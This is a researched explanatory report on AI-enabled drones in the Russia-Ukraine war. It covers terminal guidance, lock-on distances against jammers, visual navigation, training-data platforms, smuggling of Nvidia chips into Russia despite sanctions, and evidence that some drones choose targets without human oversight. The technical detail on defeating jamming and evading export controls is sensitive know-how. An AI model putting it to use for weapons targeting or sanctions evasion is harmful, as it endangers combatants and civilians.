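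This replaces much of the talking and manual calculation needed to direct artillery with a drone. CSIS reports that it cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, similar to the Khartiia officer's figure for Ukraine. A person finds and marks the target, so the software does not need to recognise anything.

Glaz/Groza is narrower than DELTA. It mainly passes a target from a drone team to the guns that will fire at it, whereas a DELTA marker is available to every authorised unit in the area. Russian units can also share positions through a companion app, ZOV Maps. Groza has also gained some functions of Ukraine's Mission Control, including a way to reserve radio frequencies so that drone crews do not jam one another.

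Russia is still pursuing a broader shared picture of the battlefield. In August 2025, it announced Svod, a system meant to show front-line commanders what is happening around them, with field trials due that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was new or a reworking of earlier projects, and Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes its rollout only as "reported". Ukrainian military sources told CSIS about another system, Astra-M, which looks like DELTA, but it was unclear whether Russia would deploy it fully.

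The Russian military rates its software for analysing images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point maturity scale, where 9 means proven in use. It rates text analysis at only 1 to 3, which means early research, and CSIS found no certified Russian military system for it in operation. Russia therefore appears to be well behind Ukraine in text-analysis tools such as Griselda, although volunteers may be adapting civilian language models without official approval.

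In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. The gap may have changed since. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told The New York Times in August 2026 that Russia was developing an equivalent to DELTA but that Ukraine still had an edge. Her study also found that Russia quickly spreads tools that work. Glaz/Groza was probably in trials in early 2024, and by August 2025 drone units and artillery batteries were using it routinely.

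## How does a drone complete its attack after losing its operator's signal?

Operators can use a marker in DELTA to send an attack drone to the right field within minutes, but the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone still has to steer it into the target by radio. The radio link often fails in the last seconds of the flight. Both armies now have some drones with software that can finish the attack without that link.

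The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses in Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. One Ukrainian pilot tried twice with ordinary attack quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts. Another pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. After Lipa and his navigator compared the camera's view with a digital map and agreed on the building, Lipa flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

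### Why the link fails near the target

A drone often loses its operator's signal just as it descends, either because portable jammers beside valuable equipment disrupt the signal or because hills or buildings block it. A relay can sometimes carry the signal over an obstacle, but CSIS found that crews do not always have one.

Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between the drone and its pilot. A lorry at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 m in that time, so the pilot may be steering towards where the lorry was.

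The time available also depends on the direction of the attack. A drone chasing the lorry at 100 km/h gains on it at only 60 km/h, so it takes six seconds to close the last 100 m. If the two are heading towards each other, the pilot has less than three seconds.

### Following a target from frame to frame

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software on board stores an image of that part of the picture. It then searches each new frame for the same pattern. At 30 frames a second, a lorry travelling at 40 km/h moves only 37 cm between frames, so the software can search just a small area around the last position. As the target shifts in the picture, the software steers the drone to stay on course for it.

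The target looks different as the drone approaches. It appears twice as wide at half the distance, and a turning vehicle shows a different side, so the software has to keep updating its stored pattern. This doesn't need a radio link, because the camera and the computer are both on the drone.

The New York Times watched a test of one such system, the Underdog module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. A test pilot sat in a van while a colleague drove an SUV along some fields. The pilot placed a cursor over the SUV and selected "pixel lock", then took his hands off the controls. The drone dived from about 65 m and had almost reached the windshield when he took over again and steered it away. For the next half-hour the driver turned and sped up, but the drone closed in each time.

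The newspaper points out that the test was easier than combat. The SUV was the only vehicle, it was driving slowly in daylight, and no branches or power lines were in the way.

Terminal guidance also fails if jamming cuts off the pilot before the software has a target to follow. Some systems therefore have a cruise mode, like the one in the howitzer example, that carries the drone through the jammed area so the pilot can search for a target on the other side. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) said it was a serious problem that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use the guidance at all.

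### How far away can a drone lock on?

A longer lock-on distance lets the pilot hand over to the drone's guidance system before the drone reaches the jamming. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 m in about 11 seconds and 1 km in 36. A portable jammer that reaches 300 m could cut the link just as a pilot with a 300 m system was about to lock on. A pilot who could lock on from 1 km would have about 25 seconds to do so before the drone came within the jammer's range.

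Published distances vary widely:

| System | Date of the report or version | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones in general, according to CSIS | Early 2025 | 300 m at first, later about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions |
| FPV drones, according to the manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko | May 2025 | Cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m |
| Underdog | Summer 2025 | 2 km, up from 400 m in early versions |
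| TFL-1, a module for FPV drones | November 2025 | 400 to 500 m |
| Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone | May 2026 | 300 to 500 m on average |

The TFL-1 figure comes from a Le Monde report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. The Hornet figure comes from Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026), which relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage. Litnarovych likewise says in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that the software takes over for the last several hundred metres.

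Some of the variation probably comes from measuring different things. A system that recognises a lorry needs more detail than one that follows whatever patch of the image the pilot has marked, and a building is visible from much farther away than a vehicle. The camera also matters. At a distance of 500 m, an FPV camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 720 pixels wide takes in 1,000 m from side to side, so a lorry 7 m long is about five pixels wide. A sharper camera or a narrower view would show more detail.

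The 1 km combat average from CSIS falls between the later figures for particular systems. TFL-1 and the Hornet work over about 500 m or less, and Underdog over up to 2 km. Since 2 km is Underdog's maximum, pilots attacking vehicles in combat may often have to lock on from closer.

### Finding the way by the ground below

Losing satellite navigation is a separate problem, and it affects long flights most. CSIS describes a strip along the border, about 60 km wide, covered by Russian electronic warfare. A drone flying at 150 km/h would take 24 minutes to cross it, long enough for a small error in its wind estimate to put it kilometres off course.

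Visual navigation corrects such errors by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images. The software picks out features in the view, such as a road junction or the bend of a river, and looks for the same arrangement in a stored image. Every point in that image has map coordinates, so a match gives the drone's position. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says this works by day and by night.

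Between matches, a drone can estimate how far it has moved by measuring how the ground shifts from one camera frame to the next, a method called visual odometry. Small errors add up, so with an error of 2 percent the estimate would be 200 m off after 10 km, until the next match corrected it. The method is also harder to use from higher up, where less ground detail is visible. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that visual odometry on its surveillance drones first worked only below 30 m, and that the company later extended it to 300 m.

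The American company Vermeer sells a visual positioning system that works at up to about 350 km/h, according to DroneXL's (2026) summary of the New York Times investigation. By summer 2025, Vermeer's technicians were fitting it to Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia. Jamming cannot affect the system because it neither sends nor receives signals.

Navigation alone can be almost enough to hit a fuel tank, because planners know where the tank is before launch. A lorry may be anywhere along a road, so somebody or something has to find it when the drone arrives. People also seem to stay involved when a target is especially important. In September 2026, a Russian security source told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, but that operators still actively control some of those sent against high-value targets (cited in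 Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

### TFL-1

TFL-1, the guidance module CSIS saw demonstrated, steers the drone during the last part of the attack and also has a cruise mode. The pilot still chooses the target and does the rest of the flying. The Fourth Law, the Kyiv company that makes the module, first disclosed it publicly in July 2025, according to Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*.

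Much of the appeal of the company's module is its low price, which CSIS put at $50 to $100 in early 2025. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* puts the price of a complete Vyriy-10 attack drone with TFL-1 at 18,500 hryvnias, which UNITED24 Media converts to $448. The module would therefore make up roughly 11 to 22 percent of the drone's price, so it would pay for itself if it saved one drone in four.

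Manufacturers can add the module to existing drone designs. In July, DroneXL (2026) reported its use on the Kolibri 10 Advance, which can reportedly fly more than 40 km. The article stressed that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike. By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using another version, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

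CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That probably covers only the autonomous functions, because CSIS says elsewhere in the study that training in them takes less than a day on average. An FPV pilot must still control height, direction and tilt by hand to bring the drone within range, and a complete beginner could easily crash before guidance takes over for the hardest few seconds.

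The Fourth Law was also testing software in early 2025 that would release a bomb automatically. The pilot would then take back control and fly the drone home, so an attack would no longer destroy the drone.

### Bumblebee and Hornet

Schmidt's venture, now called Perennial Autonomy, previously operated under names including Project Eagle and Swift Beat. Its Bumblebee drone does more before the attack than TFL-1. According to a sales pamphlet quoted in DroneXL's summary, the drone's software highlights soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones before the pilot notices them. The company's engineers told Ukrainians that a person must still designate the target.

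By spring 2025, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat flights, according to the same pamphlet. Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv reported that jamming did not seem to work on the drones. One Russian analyst wrote that no effective countermeasures existed, but Russian troops could still shoot the drones down. Another Russian report, based on a damaged Bumblebee, found weaknesses typical of a prototype.

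In April 2025, two Bumblebee drones attacked a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection. The first hit the vehicle but did not stop it, and the second immobilised it. Guidance got the drones to the vehicle, but their small warheads still had to get through its protection.

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone for targets much farther behind the front. Shumlianskyi's article puts its price at under €5,000, while Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, which republishes a France 24 investigation, puts it at $6,000. Nine of the 13 strike videos France 24 examined showed attacks more than 80 km from the front line. Shumlianskyi reports use up to 160 km away, and a defence source told Janes in September 2026 that the range was more than 200 km.

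The Hornet flies along Russian supply roads, usually below 200 m, and its software marks the vehicles it detects. Shumlianskyi writes that the operator sees these suggestions on screen and decides which target to attack. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can select a target independently, even without a connection to its pilot. He added that AI's exact role remained unclear, and Perennial Autonomy declined to comment. Both accounts could be accurate if the Hornet behaves differently when it loses its link.

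Some Hornets carry a Starlink terminal. A Hornet cruises at 100 to 120 km/h, below the 160 km/h limit on Starshield, but it can dive at up to 200 km/h. A pilot on a restricted connection would therefore lose the picture during the dive, but the drone can steer itself at that stage.

Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that automatic guidance spread first to short-range FPV drones in 2025, then to fixed-wing drones like the Hornet in 2026. The fixed-wing drones began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys that spring. By mid-2026, Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep pace with them, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

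### Russian drones with similar functions

Russia used machine vision on attack drones before Ukraine did. Stepanenko says Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. Ukraine demonstrated comparable drones in March 2024. The Lancet's early software was unreliable. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

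In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone then attacks it without help. According to Russian drone experts, its autopilot uses stored maps and image recognition, so it needs neither satellite navigation nor a radio link. Ukrainian companies offer similar systems. This description of the Tyuvik comes from Russian sources and does not show how often the drone hits its target.

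Stepanenko concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI-guided drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones while the software matured. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that examines captured weapons, has since found AI-enhanced equipment in downed Russian drones.

### What did AI do in Operation Spiderweb?

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with FPV drones. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia, and trucks carried them close to the bases in wooden cabins with roofs that opened remotely.

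Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025) reported that, three days after the operation, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) described how it had controlled the drones. The English version of the SSU's statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, says that the operation combined AI algorithms with manual control. It says that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal", and that the warhead activated automatically on contact with the target.

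The published videos show the screen of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists have used for years. It can fly a drone between preset points without AI. Winberg, in *We have the technology!*, a late-2025 article in a Swedish defence journal, concludes from the videos that some drones flew more than 6 km by themselves using GPS, then waited for a pilot to take over through the Russian mobile phone network. Janes, in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), also judges that pilots probably steered the final attacks. Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine, says in the service's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* that its best drone operators gathered at a control point that day.

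There is very little evidence that Ukraine trained AI on museum aircraft to find the bombers' weak spots. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) repeated the claim, citing only "reports". Winberg traced it to Clash Report, a Turkish social media account that gave no source.

What happened to the drones that lost their signal is less clear. Winberg suggests that planners could have programmed them to land where bombers usually parked and explode. This would look like AI to an observer, but the drones would not need to recognise an aircraft. The service's statement fits that explanation if the service was using "AI" loosely. The videos cannot rule out machine vision, though, because a drone without a connection could not have sent back pictures of its final approach.

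Spiderweb is therefore good evidence for combining a simple autopilot with remote pilots, but it is poor evidence for AI terminal guidance. The damage is also disputed. The Security Service of Ukraine said in June 2025 that it had hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. A year later, its *June 1, 2025* called all 41 "destroyed" and did not mention AI. Janes compared the videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, a total of at most 22, though it may have missed some.

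### From 10,000 drones to a goal of every drone

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were producing AI-enabled drones, and Brave1 Market, the government's online weapons marketplace, offered 46 AI products. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI.

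These numbers are hard to compare with the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, because they are counts of designs and companies instead of drones. By the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, had delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Together, these deliveries are more than eight times the 2024 purchase. Germany is also paying for Shrike FPV drones with terminal guidance from the company Auterion, according to Janes.

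Those 80,000 systems equal only about 4 percent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built in 2024. The New York Times found at the end of 2025 that fully piloted drones remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. Many units have instead responded to jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

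Automatic guidance has probably spread much further among mid-range drones. Rozouvan's source said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. At that rate, Ukraine would use about 40,000 a year, while Axe says Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of mid-range drones a year in total.

The ministry has not published the share of front-line drones that already have AI, or said which functions would count towards its goal. The AI products on Brave1 Market include software that only steadies the camera picture. A drone with only this software would still need its pilot until impact.

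## Where do the training data and the chips come from?

A drone that recognises targets needs a model trained on suitable images and a computer to run it. Ukraine has millions of labelled combat images and has begun letting allies train models on them. Russia has its own training data, but some of its most advanced drones run on American computers that sanctions are supposed to keep out of Russia.

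### Why the pictures have to match the battlefield

The early Avengers models became much less useful when the scene changed, so training images have to come from the places and seasons in which soldiers will use the model, and from the cameras they will use. Thick leaves may hide a tank in July, while in January its tracks show in the snow. A thermal camera shows a warm engine clearly against frozen ground but much less clearly against a field that has been in the sun all day.

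The training data also have to show how people and machines behave in combat. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* gives the examples of explosions seen through thermal cameras, vehicles trying to hide and drones flying under electronic warfare.

### Why drones carry small models

A large model on a distant server could recognise more kinds of object, but jamming forces the model to run on board the drone, as Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study. The drone's size, weight and battery limit the computer it can carry.

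Price also limits the choice of chip. A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer often used in robots, costs a few hundred dollars, according to Kramer's New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). A whole TFL-1 guidance module sells for $50 to $100, so a Ukrainian firm making such a module has to use a much cheaper chip and a model small enough to run on it.

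A small model is also faster. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 28 m every second. If its model processes 30 frames a second, the drone moves less than 1 m between frames. A model that is too big for the chip might process only two frames a second, and the drone would fly 14 m between them.

YOLOv5, a free recognition program that reportedly runs on one Russian drone, comes in sizes ranging from about 2 million adjustable numbers to more than 80 million. Smaller versions are generally less accurate, but developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by training them on only a few types of target. Smaller versions are also quicker to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage.

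### From combat video to a trained model

Most of Ukraine's training images come through DELTA. "The data is brought in directly by the people who are fighting," deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko told Defense News in March 2026. People then label the targets in selected frames.

The ministry offers the results to developers through a platform called Avengers Labs. The platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

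Five million frames would make only about 56 hours of continuous video. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. But length is a poor measure of training data, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and most methods need labels. The Ukrainian frames come from tens of thousands of flights, so they probably show a wide range of scenes.

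If labeling each frame took 30 seconds, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to label 5 million frames. The ministry is probably right that few private companies could build anything similar.

Developers send their code for training and testing a model to the ministry's platform. The code runs on the data there, so developers never receive the images themselves. They presumably take away the finished model, since each drone needs a copy.

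Some systems are easier to update with a new model than others. The ministry can update the detector in VEZHA, DELTA's video system, on its servers, and every user then has the new version. (The ministry now says this detector works at night as well as by day.) For drones, someone has to load the new model onto each guidance module, so drones in storage keep the old one until someone updates them.

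New weapons also have to get through military procurement. Since April 2026, the ministry has been able to buy innovative products under a simplified procedure and give them to selected units to test in combat. The results help the ministry decide whether to adopt the products, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters. Units can add footage from those trials to DELTA, where it can help train the next version.

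### Brave1 Dataroom and A1

Ukraine has a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. It uses Palantir's software, and developers must pass a security check to get access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now have access.

A Shahed is hard for an interceptor's camera to recognise from a distance. Its wingspan is about 2.5 m, so at 500 m it would be less than two pixels wide in the FPV camera view described earlier. The Dataroom has ordinary and thermal images, taken in different weather and at different times of day.

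The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that one developer can automate 95 percent of the interception process. It does not specify whether this is a share of the time or of the steps, and the remaining 5 percent could include the decision to attack.

The Defense AI Center "A1" has a broader role. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced it on 17 March 2026 as the first of several technology centres, with others to follow for drones, artillery and long-range strikes (Levytska, 2026, *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use*). Its main task is data processing. The ministry is also developing common rules for the quality, protection and use of training data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Defense AI Center “A1”*). These rules matter because a model learns badly from inconsistent labels,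 for example if one unit marks burnt-out tanks as targets and another ignores them.

### What allies get and what Ukraine gains

The Ukrainian government approved the terms for access to its AI training software on 12 March 2026. Foreign defence authorities need a treaty or an agreement with Ukraine. Companies apply to the ministry, which has 30 days to review each proposal. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, while agreements with foreign ones may set a fee. Every agreement must also cover confidentiality, monitoring, and where and how long the company may use the software. The ministry rejects companies that have Russian owners or managers, or that have businesses in Russia.

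Britain agreed on 24 August to become the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs, according to the British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A month later it was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially in drones that keep working without communications or satellite navigation (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

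To protect troops who are still fighting, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release. In March, Defense News had described the datasets as updated in almost real time. Both descriptions can be right if Ukraine adds new images quickly but makes partners wait for them.

Other allies are following. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). The Record reports that Ukraine announced a partnership in April that would give German partners battlefield information from DELTA. This is separate from Germany adopting DELTA, which will not by itself give it combat data.

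Fedorov calls the arrangement a "win-win" because partners get better training data and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner. Britain is offering help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. One pilot project will explore low-power AI chips for drones, which could let them run larger models on board.

Ukraine is less certain to benefit than its partners. Asters' summary of what each agreement must cover includes no duty to give Ukraine the finished model, so Ukraine may have to negotiate that separately. Ukraine can stop a partner from training more models, but it would struggle to take back one that the partner already has. Allies would also need images from elsewhere, since a model trained on Ukrainian fields may be worse at identifying the same Russian tanks in a Norwegian forest.

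### Objections to sharing the footage

Myronenko says the platform follows American security standards and that outside firms audit it every year. Keeping the images on the platform makes them harder to steal, but it does not protect the models, which are copied onto every drone. Some drones land without exploding. Ukrainian officials say they learned what a Russian drone had been trained to attack by examining its unencrypted Nvidia module. Russian engineers could do the same with a Ukrainian drone, then test which decoys and camouflage fool its model, though encryption would make this harder.

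The footage also shows attacks on people. UNITED24 Media describes a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to escape a drone. Removing identifying details may protect soldiers who are still alive, but the people killed on camera never consented to the use of the footage as training data.

A model can learn to spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers only if its training data include them. The ministry's list of targets includes infantry but does not mention these groups, though the full dataset may contain labelled examples of them. A supporter of the programme could argue that armies have long studied film of attacks, and that realistic images should make a model less likely to hit the wrong target.

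The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to how such models might be used, and strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Myronenko says the operator makes the decision. However, the ministry lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data, and the second gives weight to the Red Cross's objection. The first is terminal guidance. In the second, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

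Data from the war may also be used far from any battlefield. A British trial combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that detect movement, partly to protect military bases from protesters.

### Russia's data and developers

The Russian aviation research institute GosNIIAS maintains Neuroset, a state collection of training images. The institute and the drone maker Kronshtadt also developed Mushtra-E, a system for retraining recognition models on images from a unit's own drones. The system checks the new images, retrains the model and reinstalls it automatically, without sending the images to anyone else.

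This could help a unit adapt quickly to local conditions, but its model would be trained only on images from its own drones. Avengers Labs instead combines images from across the front. It is unclear how widely Russia uses Mushtra-E, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

Zala, which makes the Lancet, has been more successful. It also sells drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires, using recognition software called IRRA. A Lancet operator has described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over the final approach, and Bondar infers that the two are the same software. Civilian customers provide Zala with money and many hours of testing, but images of pipelines cannot train a model to recognise a Western tank. The company probably relies on footage from Lancet flights for that.

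Volunteers and civilian engineers designed the Molniya in small workshops, and the government then paid for mass production. Its basic guidance only follows contrast, so it needs no labelled images. The first version cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

Russia may also be training models on artificial images. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that a Russian drone with an Nvidia module had been "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A simulator can produce any number of images and label them automatically, because its software already contains each object's position. Training on simulated images probably works better for propane tanks, which look much alike, than for a howitzer under branches.

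### The foreign parts in Russian drones

For the hardware, Bondar used a database of foreign parts that Ukrainian military intelligence has found in Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the 705 components.

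These figures show where the manufacturers have their headquarters, which may not be where Russia bought the parts. Bondar found that since 2022 most of the critical chips have reached Russia through China and Hong Kong, whoever made them.

The count also includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many of the 465 may only steady the drone or control its motors. For example, Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the total, and the Swiss company STMicroelectronics makes cheap chips that are common in ordinary flight controllers.

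### Why export controls have not stopped the Jetson

The Jetson is much stronger evidence of AI, because Nvidia designed it to run AI models. Ukrainian investigators have found versions of it in Zala, V2U and Shahed-type drones. In August 2026 they reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, according to *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026).

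Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. The company told The New York Times that the Jetson Orin computer is a consumer product for students, developers and startups. It said it does not sell the computer in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. A reseller can buy the computer legally in one country and send it to Russia through another.

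In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that more than 300 companies had sent Nvidia hardware worth at least $108 million to Russia. Yle used customs records going back to February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Intermediaries operated in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland, an EU country (AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips*, 2026).

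Morales (2026) reports in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* that most of the companies exported the products only once. A company's trade with Russia may therefore be over by the time a government identifies and sanctions it.

The $108 million covers other Nvidia products as well as Jetsons, so it does not show how many drones Russia could equip. But at $300 each, 1,000 Jetson modules would cost $300,000, less than 0.3 percent of the total. A bare Jetson Orin Nano module is also smaller than a bank card, so it is easy to hide.

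The trade may be worth more than Yle's total. Bondar cites 2024 reports that Indian companies, including drug makers, had shipped servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to Russia. Yle's total may be lower because customs records can list a server under its manufacturer's name rather than Nvidia's. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so Indian law allows its companies to export such equipment. Russia could use the servers to train the models that drones carry.

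Ukrainian military intelligence wants governments to ban the re-export of listed goods to Russia, inspect shipments to risky countries more closely and involve banks in the checks (War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*). Such measures could make the modules scarcer and more expensive, but Russia can afford much higher prices. If the price of a $300 module tripled, a drone would cost $600 more, which is twice what the first Molniya cost but little more than 1 percent of the price of a Lancet.

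## Have drones in this war chosen their own targets?

Some probably have, although nobody has published complete proof for any single attack. The best evidence concerns two Russian drones: the V2U and a new version of the cheap Molniya, which killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets.

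A drone can fly and attack without a pilot and still choose nothing, if it simply goes to coordinates that somebody entered before launch.

### How the assessments changed

In March 2025 CSIS found that people still firmly controlled Ukraine's decisions to strike. That study covered Ukrainian forces, so it offers little evidence of what Russia was doing. Three months later Stepanenko looked at both armies and concluded that neither was using AI-guided drones at scale.

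Stepanenko's paper nevertheless describes a Russian drone that seems close to fully autonomous. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare reported a group of six drones with wings of different colours. They reportedly detected, classified and selected targets by themselves, and did not need an operator to authorise the final attack. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

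That rate would be 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the roughly 400 Lancets that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025. Either the estimate was too high or these were very large tests. Some of the drones may also have flown to a fixed point, so the number of launches doesn't show how many selected a target.

In April 2026 Bondar judged in a CSIS study that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U. The V2U has the same 3 kg warhead, Nvidia Jetson computer and optional petrol engine as the drones in Stepanenko's paper, so Bondar and Stepanenko were probably writing about the same aircraft. By 2026, however, Bondar had new evidence about its radio equipment.

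### What investigators found in the V2U

The V2U is a small attack drone with an estimated range of 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. It has a camera, a laser altimeter, and a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. The Jetson reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free image-recognition program.

V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried LTE modems, which an operator could have used to watch the drone's video and send commands over the mobile phone network. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate with an operator, so nobody could have picked a target for them during the flight.

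The V2U's missing modem does not show that its software chose a target. A drone without a link can still fly to preset coordinates, and it may need a fast computer to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. Russia also has a reconnaissance V2U, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and a parachute for landing, so the computer has uses besides attack. The recognition program is stronger evidence, because planners who want to hit a fixed point have little reason to install software that recognizes vehicles.

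Bondar writes that the program recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by "semantic classification". This is an odd description of YOLOv5, which normally gives each object a label such as "truck". A drone that looked only for contrast and movement might attack almost anything that stood out, whereas one that looked for trucks would be more selective but might not distinguish an army truck from a civilian one.

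### The seven V2Us of May 2025

Bondar also describes an incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. They formed a circle, waited and then began coordinated attacks. She treats this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group.

The date weakens that conclusion, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the two months after the May 2025 incident still had modems. An operator could have seen the vehicles on video and told the drones to circle and attack. Bondar does not report any examination of the wreckage that would rule this out.

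Her study has no comparable account of an attack by the later V2Us, which have no modems. The most striking behaviour and the strongest physical evidence therefore come from different versions of the drone.

Much of the underlying evidence is also Ukrainian. Bondar interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and drew on Ukrainian military intelligence and the Telegram channel of Serhii Beskrestnov, the communications specialist who reported the Starshield speed limit. She compared these sources with Russian ones and the views of foreign experts, but did not examine the drones herself. "Likely" seems right for the V2U as a system, but too strong for the May attack alone.

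### Molniyas without antennas

When Bondar's study appeared, the Molniya's known guidance could only follow contrast. Ukraine says Russia began testing a more autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).

sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units first shot down some of these drones in late June. According to preliminary information, the drones came from Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade, which typically launched up to 10 at various times of day. The article promotes the Ukrainian interceptors that shot them down, so it may overstate how difficult they were to hit.

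On 1 July Beskrestnov, who also advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone had struck a target without a pilot controlling it. The drone had a camera and a computer but no communication antennas, according to Infox's *Российский дрон «Молния» осуществил атаку без пилота* (2026). He expected that most drones would soon be able to fly to an assigned zone, recognise targets and attack them.

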